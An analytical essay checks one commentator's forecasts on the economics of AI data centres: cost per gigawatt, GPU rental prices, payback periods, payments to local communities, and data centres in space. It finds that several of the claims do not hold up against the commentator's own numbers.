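In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to raise $5–7 trillion for a network of chip factories. Established manufacturers such as TSMC would run the factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*. Fortune (2024) noted that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. The New York Times reported that TSMC's executives dismissed Altman as a "podcasting bro", according to Digital Trends' *TSMC rejects ‘Podcasting Bro’ Sam Altman’s $7 trillion fab plan*.

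Nobody has raised $7 trillion, but the sums have become less outlandish. In late 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion, a fifth of that figure, though they may not all be built. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a $500 billion project, and in early 2026 The Information (2026) ran a headline about OpenAI's scramble for computing power "After Stargate Stalled".

Ate-a-Pi's round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt was about right for these plans. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, quotes a total of over $400 billion for 7 GW across OpenAI's announced sites, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. At 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, Ate-a-Pi's estimate comes to $100,000 per GPU, including the infrastructure around it.

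The estimates of income are shakier. Ate-a-Pi said that a $50 billion cluster brings in about $30 billion a year at a gross margin of 70%, which leaves $21 billion, and that such clusters pay for themselves in 12 to 24 months. But $50 billion divided by $21 billion a year is nearly 29 months. Ate-a-Pi also put the rent of a GPU at $2–3 an hour on the spot market and $20–30 on longer contracts. This is odd, since a longer commitment usually earns a discount. If a 1 GW site rented out all 500,000 GPUs for every hour of the year, the various prices would give these results:

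| Price per GPU-hour | Revenue per year | Time to earn back $50 billion at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $11 billion | 6.5 years |
| $6.85 | $30 billion | 2.4 years |
| $25 | $110 billion | 8 months |
| $50 | $219 billion | 4 months |

Neither of Ate-a-Pi's price ranges produces $30 billion, which would take about $7 an hour, so the payback claim fails on Ate-a-Pi's own numbers. It cannot yet be tested against actual income because operators rarely publish that figure for a single site.

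Ate-a-Pi used the same numbers to argue that operators facing local opposition to data centres might have to offer the public something like half their margin, or $10 billion a year. Ate-a-Pi also said nobody was yet discussing a "nuisance fee" of $20 per GPU-hour. But $10 billion a year is only about $2.30 per GPU-hour. A $20 fee would cost $88 billion a year, nearly three times the site's revenue. Even paying $10 billion would lengthen the payback time to four and a half years, by which time newer chips might have made the old ones much less valuable.

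Ate-a-Pi dismissed operators who hope ten cents an hour will be enough. On a site of this size, ten cents an hour comes to $438 million a year, or about $15,000 for each resident of the 29,000-person county the hosts had been discussing. Labenz had suggested much smaller payments, modelled on Alaska's yearly payment to its residents, which would cost tens of millions of dollars. If money can win consent at all, it may take much less than Ate-a-Pi supposed. Ate-a-Pi had earlier raised a better objection, that local politicians grant the permits and might resent payments that bypassed them.

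Ate-a-Pi's boldest forecast was that resistance would push the price of computing on the ground up to $50–80 per GPU-hour. That would bring it closer to the roughly $100 at which, as Ate-a-Pi understood it, Elon Musk's plan for data centres in space would make sense. The forecast has no date, so it can't be tested yet, but it looks unlikely. At $50 an hour, a single gigawatt site would have to bring in $219 billion a year, slightly more than Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Customers would give up many uses of AI long before paying that much. Dylan Patel does not expect GPUs in space this decade.
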